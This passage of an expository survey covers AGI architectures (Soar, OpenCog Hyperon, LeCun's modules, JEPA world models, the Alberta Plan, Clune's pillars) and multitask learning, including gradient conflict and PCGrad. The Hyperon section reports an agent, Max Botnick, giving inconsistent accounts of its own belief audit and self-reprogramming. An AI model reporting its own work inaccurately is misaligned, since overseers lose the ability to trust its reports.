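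Suppose Soar controls a delivery robot that has to take a box to the third floor of a hospital. One rule proposes the lift, another proposes the ramp, and no rule prefers either, so Soar reaches an impasse. It then automatically creates a substate in working memory, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, and the robot's new problem is to choose between the two. The robot might retrieve an episode in which a parked trolley blocked the ramp, and pick the lift. A process called chunking then turns the solution into a new rule, so the robot does not reach the same impasse again.

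Chunking lets Soar learn after deployment, and new rules do not overwrite old ones. But chunking can only preserve conclusions that the agent reached with knowledge it already had. Soar specifies where knowledge goes and how the system uses it, but not how a machine would acquire the enormous amount of knowledge that a nurse has.

One approach is to have a person teach the system. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (posted in 2025, but describing work done more than a decade earlier) reports on a Soar agent that learned words from a human instructor. When the agent learned a verb, it stored how to carry out the action as a rule it could use immediately. It built the meanings of spatial words from simpler spatial relations. This is real learning from very few lessons, but it depends on an instructor to give the lessons and on the simpler relations,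 which the designers supplied in advance.

Designers also disagree about how to divide up a mind. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) contrasts Soar, which puts skills first, with Companion, which puts concepts first. Companion has a single long-term memory and, unlike Soar, no system-wide mechanism that automatically records episodes. Which parts a mind needs is still a matter of judgement, since two mature designs differ on something as basic as episodic memory.

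### OpenCog Hyperon

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, was put off rule-based systems early because he thought it absurd to write all of a mind's knowledge by hand. His own designs go back to Webmind in the late 1990s. The latest is OpenCog Hyperon, which Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenCog Hyperon* as a nearly complete rewrite of an earlier system that was too slow and too hard to use.

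All of Hyperon's parts share one store of knowledge, the Atomspace, a graph in which links can connect other links as well as items, so it can hold statements about statements. Programmers work on it in a new language, MeTTa. Suppose the Atomspace contains the statement that if x is human, x is mortal. When a program queries what follows from Socrates being human, the interpreter looks for a stored pattern that fits, replaces x with Socrates, and returns that Socrates is mortal. MeTTa programs are themselves pieces of the graph, so one program can inspect and rewrite another, or itself.

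The designers want several kinds of reasoning and learning to work on this shared store, and they call the intended effect cognitive synergy. When one method gets stuck, the system restates the problem in a form that another can handle, much as a person who can't solve a geometry problem in symbols might draw it. The shared store removes one difficulty of hybrid systems, because the parts no longer need a translator between each pair. But the system still has to choose which method to try next, and that choice is most of the difficulty when there are many methods and a large graph.

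In 2026 the project produced OmegaClaw. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* calls it the first part of Hyperon that an average person can chat with. Ordinary language models conduct the conversation, and Hyperon adds a layer of memory and reasoning that he calls "thin but real". In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues had written that language models "or anything centered on these" could not reach human-level AGI.

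His evidence is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. Goertzel gave the agent a mathematical paper, written largely by other language models, on when honesty benefits an intelligent system. The agent objected that the main theorem assumed a system could detect its own false beliefs. It cited an earlier audit of seven of its beliefs about itself, in which it had recognised the inflated ones only after a colleague of Goertzel's challenged them. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the theorem.

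The objection was good, but the agent's reports of the audit are hard to reconcile. In one message, it reported that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that the colleague's challenge exposed them. In a later message, it reported that the colleague caught two of the seven. According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself, but the agent reported that its new auditing code was "validated but dormant". Goertzel does not compare the agent with the same language model working without Hyperon, so the story is weak evidence for the architecture. He says that the agent is not human-level AGI. It still lacks sophisticated control of its inferences, a way to create new concepts, and trained connections between the language model and the Atomspace.

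### LeCun's six modules

LeCun dislikes the word "general", but he has published a plan for a complete agent with six modules. He calls the document a position paper that expresses his vision (LeCun, 2022).

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- **The world model** predicts which states would follow from a proposed sequence of actions.
- **The cost module** gives each predicted state a number that stands for discomfort. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, explain that one part of this cost is fixed, and that a second part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.
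- **The actor** searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory** stores current and predicted states with their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it. If the cost module predicts a bad outcome, the agent can use the gradient to find small changes to its actions that would improve the outcome, and adjust its plan before it moves.

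The configurator would make the agent general. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes it as the key module that lets one architecture handle many tasks. It is also the most vaguely described module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says it would prepare the other modules "possibly by modulating" their parameters, a description that leaves largely unexplained how it would learn to do so for a task it had not been prepared for.

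*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), because he considers large language models a dead end. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture at Brown University, he asked why AI can write code and win at the mathematics olympiad but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

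### What JEPA world models can do so far

Researchers have developed the world model further than any other part of the plan. They build it as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact description of the next scene instead of its pixels. For example, a camera above a table records every reflection in a glass. Nobody can predict all of those reflections, and a robot moving the glass only needs a prediction of where the glass will be.

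In a typical system an encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, z. The world model takes the recent z's and a proposed action and predicts the next z, then feeds its own prediction back in to look further ahead. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result, which the encoder turns into a goal description. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

‖ẑ(t+H) − z(goal)‖₁,

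where ẑ(t+H) is the predicted description H steps from now and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It tries many random sequences of actions, keeps those that end nearest the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) showed that this can work with very little robot data. It trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a world model on less than 62 hours of robot video. The system picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories without further training.

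In October 2026 researchers at Meta built a much larger version. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot, with 15,022 hours of video in all. They wanted to know whether the error of such a model falls predictably with computing power. The curve that worked best was

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C),

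where L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computation in training, E is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. They fitted it to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the larger ones on real-robot data to within about 0.0006, where E was about 0.2.

In simulation, models gained abilities in a regular order. They could move an arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. They could get round an obstacle after about 10²¹, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

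The results on a real robot arm were much more modest. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes, for comparison, two models that take written instructions.

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π₀-FAST | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Zholus and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models, because the π models were trained differently and received their goals in words. They suspect that π₀.₅ failed at lifting because the verb "lift" is rare in its robot data. RoboJEPA, which follows LeCun's alternative approach, avoids that problem by taking its goal from a picture, but it cannot yet clear a dinner table either. It completes only about one in four pick-and-place attempts, and it needs several seconds on multiple processors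 to make a plan.

More computing power alone may not fix this, because the fitted curve implied that the models were already close to the lowest error possible with their data and training method. When Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, the estimated minimum error fell and the larger models became better at getting round obstacles.

Planning far ahead is difficult because errors accumulate at each step. To address this, LeCun proposed a hierarchy of world models working at different timescales. According to *VJEPA* (2026), he first set this out only as a concept. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, have now built one in *H-JEPA* (2026). Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down. This repeats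 until the bottom level chooses the movements.

In a test on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, a single-level model reached the goal 18 per cent of the time. A three-level model reached it 73 per cent of the time and needed less computation for planning. The upper levels kept the robot's position but did not retain the exact pose of its legs, so the distance they measured to the goal fell steadily along the corridors. At the bottom level, almost every distant place measured as equally far from the goal, so the distance gave the planner no guidance.

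The gains were uneven. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63 per cent. In a block-pushing task, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. On video of real robots, a version of the model learned to represent the background but not the arm. Its plans were worthless until Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, working out which action had led from one state to the next. They only compared the planned paths with those of human operators, and haven't yet used the hierarchy to control a physical robot.

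The successes also cover only some of LeCun's modules. Perception and the world model are trained networks, but the actor is a standard search procedure, and the distance to a goal picture stands in for the cost module. A researcher takes the picture and lengthens the planning horizon for harder tasks, which the configurator is supposed to do. A picture cannot show that a patient has understood her prescription, so the method has no obvious training signal for much of a nurse's work. Most of these models also predict a single future. *VJEPA* proposes a version that predicts a range of possible futures, which would matter whenever a patient might react in two very different ways.

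French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that researchers have recently applied JEPA methods to finance and self-driving cars, and presents this as an argument that one framework can cover all these fields. So far, the fields share a way of training models, but nobody has shown a single trained model that can trade shares, drive and pick up cups.

### The Alberta Plan

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published the Alberta Plan with colleagues in 2022. It is a long-term programme for building agents capable of "sustained, open-ended learning", in the words of *Position* (2026), and it is organised around how the agent learns over time rather than around a list of parts. The agent has four components, which summarise what it perceives, choose actions, predict future reward and predict the effects of actions. It learns all four continually from its own experience,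 with no separate training stage after which the parameters stay fixed.

This puts the fifth requirement, learning after deployment, at the centre of the design, while most current systems treat it as an addition. It also means starting with problems that other plans pass over, such as how to set the step size of training updates. Engineers normally tune it before the system goes into use, but an agent that learns for years has to adjust its own step size, raising it when its surroundings change and lowering it when they are stable. *Position* cites a 2024 experiment in which Degris and colleagues found that RMSProp and Adam, two of the most widely used training methods, were unsuitable for this even in a simple case, though researchers still use both in continual learning.

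The Alberta Plan is therefore more a sequence of research problems than a blueprint. It may be right to put continual learning first, since engineers will eventually have to update an architecture that cannot keep learning. But it has demonstrated much less on practical tasks than the JEPA programme has, and nothing comparable to a language model's range.

### Clune's three pillars

Clune's case for searching for the design rests mainly on the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write the whole system by hand, and failed. They then hand-designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything, and the resulting systems worked better and were easier to apply to new problems. Clune expected the design of learning systems to be automated in the same way. He also argues that the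 approach has already worked once, because evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human brain. Evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how much of that a cleverer search could avoid.

He calls such a search an AI-generating algorithm and says it needs three pillars.

The first is learned architectures, in which a program proposes a network design, trains it, measures its performance, and uses the result to propose better designs. By 2019, designs found this way had outperformed the best human designs on two heavily studied image recognition tests.

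The second is meta-learning, in which the learning algorithm is itself learned. In one version, an outer process trains a network on many tasks and adjusts its starting parameters so that it can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. In another, the parameters stay fixed and the network learns a new task through changes in its internal activity. Clune's group also trained networks, including one that learned 600 tasks in sequence, in which some units switch learning on or off elsewhere in the network so that a new skill does not overwrite an old one.

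The No Free Lunch theorem still applies to meta-learning. A network trained on many mazes becomes good at learning mazes, but somebody has to choose what it trains on. Clune's third pillar, which he considers the hardest, would automate that choice by generating environments in an order suited to what the learner can already do. Programs that play against themselves automatically get a steadily harder opponent, but the game stays the same, so practising Go won't teach a program to drive.

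The generator needs its own measure of success, and the intelligence of the learners its environments produce doesn't work as one. Clune notes that an intelligence test gives no guidance early on, because every bacterium would score zero. Later, it can reward changes that lead to a dead end. He points out that nobody trying to heat food faster would have thought to fund radar research, which led to the microwave oven. One early alternative produced a growing collection of new mazes and required only that at least one agent could solve each of them. This method can keep producing new mazes, but none of them contain patients for an agent to learn to treat.

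### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do some AI research. Laboratories use language models that have learned from human writing, and these work as programmers and experimenters on existing methods. Clune had in mind an algorithm that starts with almost nothing. Fried reported that OpenAI used other models to help supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra.

Human researchers build on what they learned in earlier projects. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five leading agents on nine families of related research tasks and let them keep code, hypotheses and procedures from one task to the next. On average, they found better solutions sooner. Under stricter controls, including one that equalised the number of candidate solutions, only Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage. Agents could lose the benefit by sticking to old ideas, searching weakly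 after a good start, or choosing the wrong solution at the end.

Automated research could plausibly find a general method. The assembly problem that worried Clune is largely a matter of trying combinations and measuring the results, and agents can run far more experiments than a team of people. They can also work on all three of his pillars, or on LeCun's configurator, without anyone deciding in advance which plan is right. If an improved model is better at research, it can also speed up the search for the next one.

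But a process that might discover a general method is not itself a general method. An agent that designs a better robot controller does not thereby move a patient, and whatever it designs must still meet the six requirements. The search also depends on measurement. Agents make fast progress when a computer can score each attempt in seconds, but they have no such score for calming a frightened patient, and testing a new way to insert a cannula takes as long as the procedure does.

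Automated research might make the unified method less important. If agents could build a specialised system for any task within a day and at little cost, employers would get much of the benefit expected of AGI from thousands of separate systems. A hospital could accept that arrangement for reading scans, but a visitor who has just collapsed in the corridor can't wait for a system to be built.

### Whether AGI is a good goal for the field

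All of these plans assume that a single general system is worth aiming at. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The shared term creates an illusion of agreement, vague goals encourage bad science, and technical definitions hide choices about values. Luck and financial incentives can decide which goals win. Promises of generality let researchers put off hard decisions, and the people whose work or lives the technology would change have little say.

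Two of these traps apply especially to whole-system plans. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the postponement of decisions "generality debt". A team building a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, which a team building a tool to calculate drip rates can't do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count at least eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from performing a wide variety of tasks to handling unseen data, and most papers that rely on the word don't define it.

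Bad science comes partly from confusing exploration with confirmation. Goertzel's conversation with his agent is reasonable exploration and might suggest a good experiment, but it can't confirm that the architecture works. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score has been cited as a definition that leaves its assumptions about values unexamined, and the negligible weight it gives to a hospital ward supports that criticism.

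They recommend that the field adopt many specific goals, pursue them by different methods, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting people.

Defenders of AGI can answer that the field needs better definitions, and some have tried to supply them, for example by dividing AGI into levels as engineers do with self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out the success of this approach. They still reject it because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

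One argument for planning a whole system is that some problems appear only when somebody tries to build one. Specialists who each pursue a well-defined goal have little reason to study how one model could learn a new skill without losing an old one, or how a planner should use uncertain perceptions. Brachman made this complaint about the field in 2005, and Clune repeated it in 2019. A general aim can still lead to specific experiments. Zholus and colleagues, whose programme was very broad, reported that their best model succeeds at 27 per cent of pick-and-place attempts, a figure that anyone with the same robot can check.

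A historical example from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues supports this reply. They cite the long neglect of deep learning as a warning about what happens when a field crowds out unpopular ideas. General-purpose learning was one of those ideas, so a field with many goals should have room for it too. Their criticism is much stronger against AGI as a slogan or as the field's only aim, since researchers can't tell from either what to measure.

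## Training one network on many tasks

The simplest way to get one system that does many tasks is to train a single network on all of them at once, rather than design a whole mind. Researchers call this multitask learning. It is relevant to the second requirement, joint training without loss, and to Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that negative transfer makes one broad system worse than a set of specialists.

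### The multitask objective

Suppose a hospital wants a network that reads a patient's chart and predicts the risk of infection, the risk of kidney failure and the length of the stay. Most of the network's parameters, θₛ, serve all three tasks. Each task i also has some parameters of its own, θᵢ, often only the last few layers. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses,

L = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(θₛ, θᵢ),

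where Lᵢ is the loss on task i and wᵢ is a positive weight that the developers choose. They can also set the weights through the data. If 30 per cent of the examples in each training step come from one task, that task has a weight of 0.3.

Rich Caruana developed this approach in the 1990s, and researchers still cite his *Multitask Learning* (1997). His idea was that the examples for one task contain information that helps with related tasks. A network trained only to predict infection from a few hundred patient charts might rely on a coincidence in them. If it also has to predict kidney failure and length of stay from the same internal features, a feature that reflects how ill the patient is will help with all three predictions, while a coincidence probably won't. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) summarises the expected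 benefits as better accuracy, better performance on new examples and less need for data.

### How two tasks can conflict

Sharing has a cost when two tasks need different values of the same parameter. Take a model with a single parameter, θ, and two tasks, A and B, with the losses

L_A = (θ − 1)² and L_B = 4(θ + 1)².

A model trained only on A would set θ to 1, one trained only on B would set it to −1, and each would reach a loss of zero. A shared model has to minimise the sum of the two losses. The slope of the sum is 2(θ − 1) + 8(θ + 1), or 10θ + 6, which is zero at θ = −0.6. The loss is then 2.56 on A and 0.64 on B. Developers can shift this compromise by changing the weights, but they can't remove it. If they weight A four times as heavily, θ moves to 0, and the losses become 1 on A and 4 on B.

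We can add a second parameter, φ, and a number c that identifies the task, 0 for A and 1 for B. The model then uses θ + φc wherever it previously used θ. With θ = 1 and φ = −2, it uses 1 on task A and −1 on task B, and both losses are zero.

| Model | Value used on A | Value used on B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared θ, equal weights | −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
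| Shared θ, A weighted four times as heavily | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Shared θ plus φ and the task's identity | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for sharing therefore depends on the model's capacity, meaning whether it has enough parameters to treat the tasks differently, and on whether its input identifies the task. Extra capacity wouldn't help if c were the same on both tasks, because φ would then only shift θ, and the losses would go back to 2.56 and 0.64. Similarly, a nurse explains an operation differently to a surgeon and to the patient's family. A model that has to write both explanations must compromise, however large it is, if nothing in its input shows who will read them.

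### One model for eight tasks

Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, trained one network on tasks that look very different: classifying photographs, captioning images, recognising speech, parsing English sentences (working out their grammatical structure) and translating in four directions. Small separate networks converted images, sound and text into a common form, and a shared central network did most of the computation. A command token such as "To-English" specified the task, like the number c above.

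They then trained the same design on single tasks. The table gives the percentage of output tokens that each version got right.

| Task | All eight together | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 66 | 67 |
| English to German | 72 | 71 |
| Speech recognition | 41 | 23 |
| Parsing | 98 | 97 |

Joint training barely reduced performance on tasks with plenty of data and improved it on those with little. When trained only on parsing, the network parsed 11.7 per cent of sentences without any error. Adding only the photographs raised this to 12.7 per cent, and training on all eight tasks raised it to 14.5 per cent. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that even tasks this different share some basic computations.

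Some of the joint model's gain may have come from its size, however. Two of its layers each contained 240 small sub-networks, of which it used four at a time, while the single-task versions had only 60. The joint model also performed well below the best specialised systems of 2017. Its top five guesses included the right label for 86 per cent of photographs, compared with 95 per cent for the best classifier, and it scored 30.5 on a standard measure of English–French translation, compared with 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gap to narrow.

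### Which tasks help each other

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, studied five vision tasks: labelling the objects in an image, estimating distances, working out which way each surface faces, finding distinctive points and tracing edges. They trained a network for each of the 31 possible combinations, including each task alone, using about 4 million images from scans of some 600 buildings.

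The table shows results for the smaller of the two network designs. The figures are average percentage changes in total loss, and positive numbers mean the shared network did better.

| Tasks sharing a network | Against separate networks of full size | Against separate networks with the same total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.6 | −1.2 |
| 3 | −7.2 | +4.2 |
| 4 | −10.7 | +4.9 |
| 5 | −19.0 | +0.3 |

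Five full-size networks easily beat one network that did all five tasks, but they used five times as much computation. When total computation was equal, sharing a network usually gave slightly better results. People who disagree about whether multitask learning works may be making different comparisons.

Tasks were much more likely to benefit from being paired in a network with about four times as many parameters. Compared with separate networks half the size, the average pair went from about 1 per cent worse to 13.5 per cent better. Most of that gain came from predicting edges and distinctive points, while predictions of which way surfaces face got about 4 per cent worse.

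It was very hard to predict which tasks would help each other. The pattern in the small network had almost no correlation (0.08) with the pattern in the large one. Similar tasks did not reliably train better together, and the results did not match earlier measurements of how well a network trained on one task could be adapted to another. Sharing did not help more when data were scarce, although researchers commonly assume that it does. Adding surface direction improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairs, but predictions of surface direction itself tended to get worse. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that many factors besides the nature of the tasks affect how well they train together.

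With enough computation for five full-size networks, the best solution for the small design used three networks trained on three tasks each and two trained on a single task each. The three-task networks gave the best object labels, distances and edges, and the single-task networks did best on the other two tasks. Trying every combination of tasks to find such a solution soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations roughly doubles with each new task and passes a million at twenty tasks.

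Tasks that look related can still interfere with each other. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained networks to predict an alloy's electrical resistance, its hardness and whether it can form a glass, all of which depend on the atoms in the alloy. Joint training reduced the share of variation that the model explained from 0.90 to 0.84 for resistance and from 0.83 to 0.69 for hardness, but it raised the share of glass-forming alloys that the model found from 62 to 72 per cent. Kang attributes the losses to resistance and hardness following different mathematical laws. The data were also unbalanced, with 52,388 measurements of resistance and only 800 of hardness, and weighting hardness 65 times as heavily was not enough to compensate.

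### Gradient conflict and PCGrad

Many researchers trace negative transfer to the gradients. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to the shared parameters. If training takes a small step of size η to improve task 1, the loss on task 2 changes by about

−η (g₁ · g₂),

where g₁ · g₂ is the inner product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the inner product is negative, the step that improves task 1 makes task 2 worse, and the gradients are said to conflict. Geometrically, they point more than 90 degrees apart.

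Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that conflict between task gradients is harmless on its own, because following their sum still lowers the total loss. They think it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface is sharply curved. A step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients.

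Their remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. When g₁ · g₂ is negative, it makes the replacement

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

where ‖g₂‖² is the squared length of g₂. It treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and then adds the two results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

For example, let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1 and the squared length of g₂ is 2, so g₁ becomes (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to g₂. Likewise, g₂ becomes (0, 1). The plain sum of the original gradients is (0, 1), whose inner product with g₁ is zero, so a small step along it would not improve task 1. The PCGrad sum is (0.5, 1.5), and a small step along it improves task 1 while improving task 2 as much as the plain sum would.

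PCGrad can also get stuck. In the earlier example with one parameter, the two gradients point in opposite directions between −1 and 1, so the projection reduces both to zero. Training that started at θ = 0 would stay there with a total loss of 5, although θ = −0.6 gives 3.2. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad can stop at such points, but they expect this to be rare in practice because each step uses a small random batch of data, which makes the gradients noisy.

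On a collection of small photographs divided into 20 tasks, a shared network trained with PCGrad classified 71 per cent correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a network that sends different tasks through different parts raised its accuracy from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent.

### Whether special training methods are worth using

PCGrad was one of many such methods, and in 2022 two groups tested whether any of them beat the ordinary weighted sum. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The best models formed a curve called the Pareto front, where improving one language makes the other worse. PCGrad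 and four other methods all produced models on this curve, so a developer could have got the same results by choosing the right weights.

Xin and colleagues suggest that earlier papers had often reported gains because researchers tuned the ordinary method too little. Changing which learning rates were tried (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random starting point. The special methods were also slow, because computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. When Xin and colleagues used a deeper network instead, which slowed training by a similar amount, the whole trade-off curve between the two languages shifted and both improved.

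Kurin and colleagues gave every task the same weight. On four benchmarks with between 2 and 50 tasks, this plain sum did as well as special methods such as PCGrad, once the researchers added standard protections against overfitting (learning accidents of the training data). On 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum to go through the data. Kurin and colleagues think the special methods help mainly by reducing overfitting.

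That could explain a puzzle in Kang's results. Kang attributes the original drop in the hardness score to conflicting gradients, and PCGrad raised the score to 0.855, slightly above that of a separate model. But the gradients Kang reports are 66 to 75 degrees apart, so they do not conflict by Yu and colleagues' definition. Either the gradients conflicted only in some batches, or PCGrad helped for another reason.

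More recent work on transformers has reopened the question. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, fine-tuned four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages at once. They applied PCGrad and two similar methods separately to blocks of parameters, which kept memory use close to that of ordinary training. On tests in the eight languages, all three methods scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than ordinary training and 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than a version that balanced the languages.

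These gains are small but consistent across all four models. They don't quite contradict the 2022 findings, because Xin and colleagues tried a range of weights, while Hoang and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary and balanced mixtures. Hoang and colleagues did answer the objection about computing requirements. They also found that conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often the earliest or the last, though correcting the whole model at once worked about as well.

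Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, found that giving each task its own copy of the few layers where conflicts are concentrated leads to overfitting in vision transformers. They cite an argument that some conflict is useful because it stops the network from fitting any one task too closely. Their method leaves the shared parameters alone and adjusts or adds tokens for each task.

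*CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a small correction to the shared parameters, made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, which has a million parameters, two matrices with a shared dimension of 8 need only 16,000 numbers. During training, the method repeatedly merges the tasks' corrections into one, keeping mainly the directions they have in common. On three vision benchmarks, the best versions of the merged model beat separate models by 2.8 to 5 per cent. Joint training can therefore sometimes outperform specialist models, at least on groups of related tasks that researchers have chosen for study.

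### Whether interference shrinks as models grow

The best evidence on scale comes from languages, because researchers can add them one at a time and measure each in the same way. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of fixed size helps up to a point and then makes the model worse at all of them. With more capacity, a model trained on 30 languages could match one trained on seven.

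Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, varied model size. They used 15 million pairs of English and Spanish sentences, a fifth of the training data, and compared each shared model with one trained only on the Spanish pairs. At 11 million and 44 million parameters, adding the other languages made Spanish translation much worse. At 176 million it no longer did, and at about 700 million the shared model was clearly better than the Spanish one. The amount of data and Spanish's share of it also mattered. When there was plenty of Spanish data, the number of other languages and their similarity to Spanish made little difference.

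Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the evidence to 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The penalty for adding languages fell as models grew, but multilingual training still needed more computation to reach the same loss, especially in English. They also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others in models of 2 billion parameters. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less than other pairs did, though still slightly on average. This effect of similarity was stronger than the one Shaham and colleagues had found.

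Besides size, what a model has already learned seems to affect how much new tasks interfere. Hoang and colleagues compared two models of 8 billion parameters and found frequent, severe conflicts in Llama 3 but only occasional ones in Qwen3, which was already much better at the languages involved.

Language models represent a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how much longer these lists must be as languages are added. They required that words with the same meaning in different languages have similar embeddings, and that the relations between meanings be the same in every language. They proved that, under these requirements, the length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra numbers would be enough for all of the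 world's 7,000 languages.

Bafna and colleagues' construction resembles the parameter φ in the earlier example. Each embedding has one part for the meaning and a short second part for the language. The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. They conclude that the interference seen in practice comes from data and training conditions. The proof also relies on the languages expressing the same meanings, and calculating a dose and finding a vein have no equivalent shared content.

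The evidence that larger models suffer less interference is strong for languages but much thinner for mixtures of very different tasks. Results from Standley and colleagues' larger network also suggest that size helps, but that network had only 16.5 million parameters, and some pairs of tasks still made each other worse. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that negative transfer is real, but these results don't support treating it as a fixed drawback of generality.

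### What developers must supply in advance

All of these experiments began with a list of tasks, and no such list covers a nurse's whole job. Kaiser and colleagues' network learned the meaning of each command token during training, so it had no command for any task beyond the eight it was trained on.

Each task on the list also needs data and a loss. Hoang and colleagues got most of their data easily, by having a language model translate 1,630 English examples into seven other languages. This works because a translated example is still an example of the same task. Translating discharge letters would not produce data for learning to insert a cannula. Some tasks, such as calming a frightened patient, have no obvious loss.

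Developers must also choose how much of the training data comes from each task. One common method raises each task's share of the data to the power 1/T, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If two languages make up 90 and 10 per cent of the data, T = 1 keeps those shares, T = 2 gives 75 and 25, and T = 5 gives about 61 and 39. Many developers had used T = 5 by convention. Shaham and colleagues found that 1 or 2 was often better in larger models, for rare languages as well as common ones.

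Tuning can improve a poor choice of weights, but someone still has to decide how much each task matters. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, one special method, MGDA, beat PCGrad when French counted for nine-tenths of the score but lost to it when the languages counted equally. A hospital would have to decide how much better its discharge letters must become to justify a slightly higher rate of wrong doses. With two tasks, developers can train several models with different weights and let the hospital choose, but they can't do that for ten thousand tasks.

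There is some evidence that training a model on a set of tasks can also improve it at other tasks. After training on eight languages with one of the special methods, Llama 3's average score on five other languages rose from 44.3 to 52.8. But the model had already learned from a vast collection of text that nobody had divided into tasks.

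## One model for text, games and robots

Kaiser and colleagues' network could label a photograph or translate a sentence, but it could not move anything. Much of a nurse's work is moving in response to what she sees, hears and feels. One way to handle movement and language in the same model is to write movements as tokens. Training a model to predict the next token works the same way whether the token stands for a word fragment, a button on a game controller or a small turn of a robot's elbow. The model can then learn to finish sentences, play video games and stack blocks using the same kind of loss.

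### How Gato turned actions into tokens

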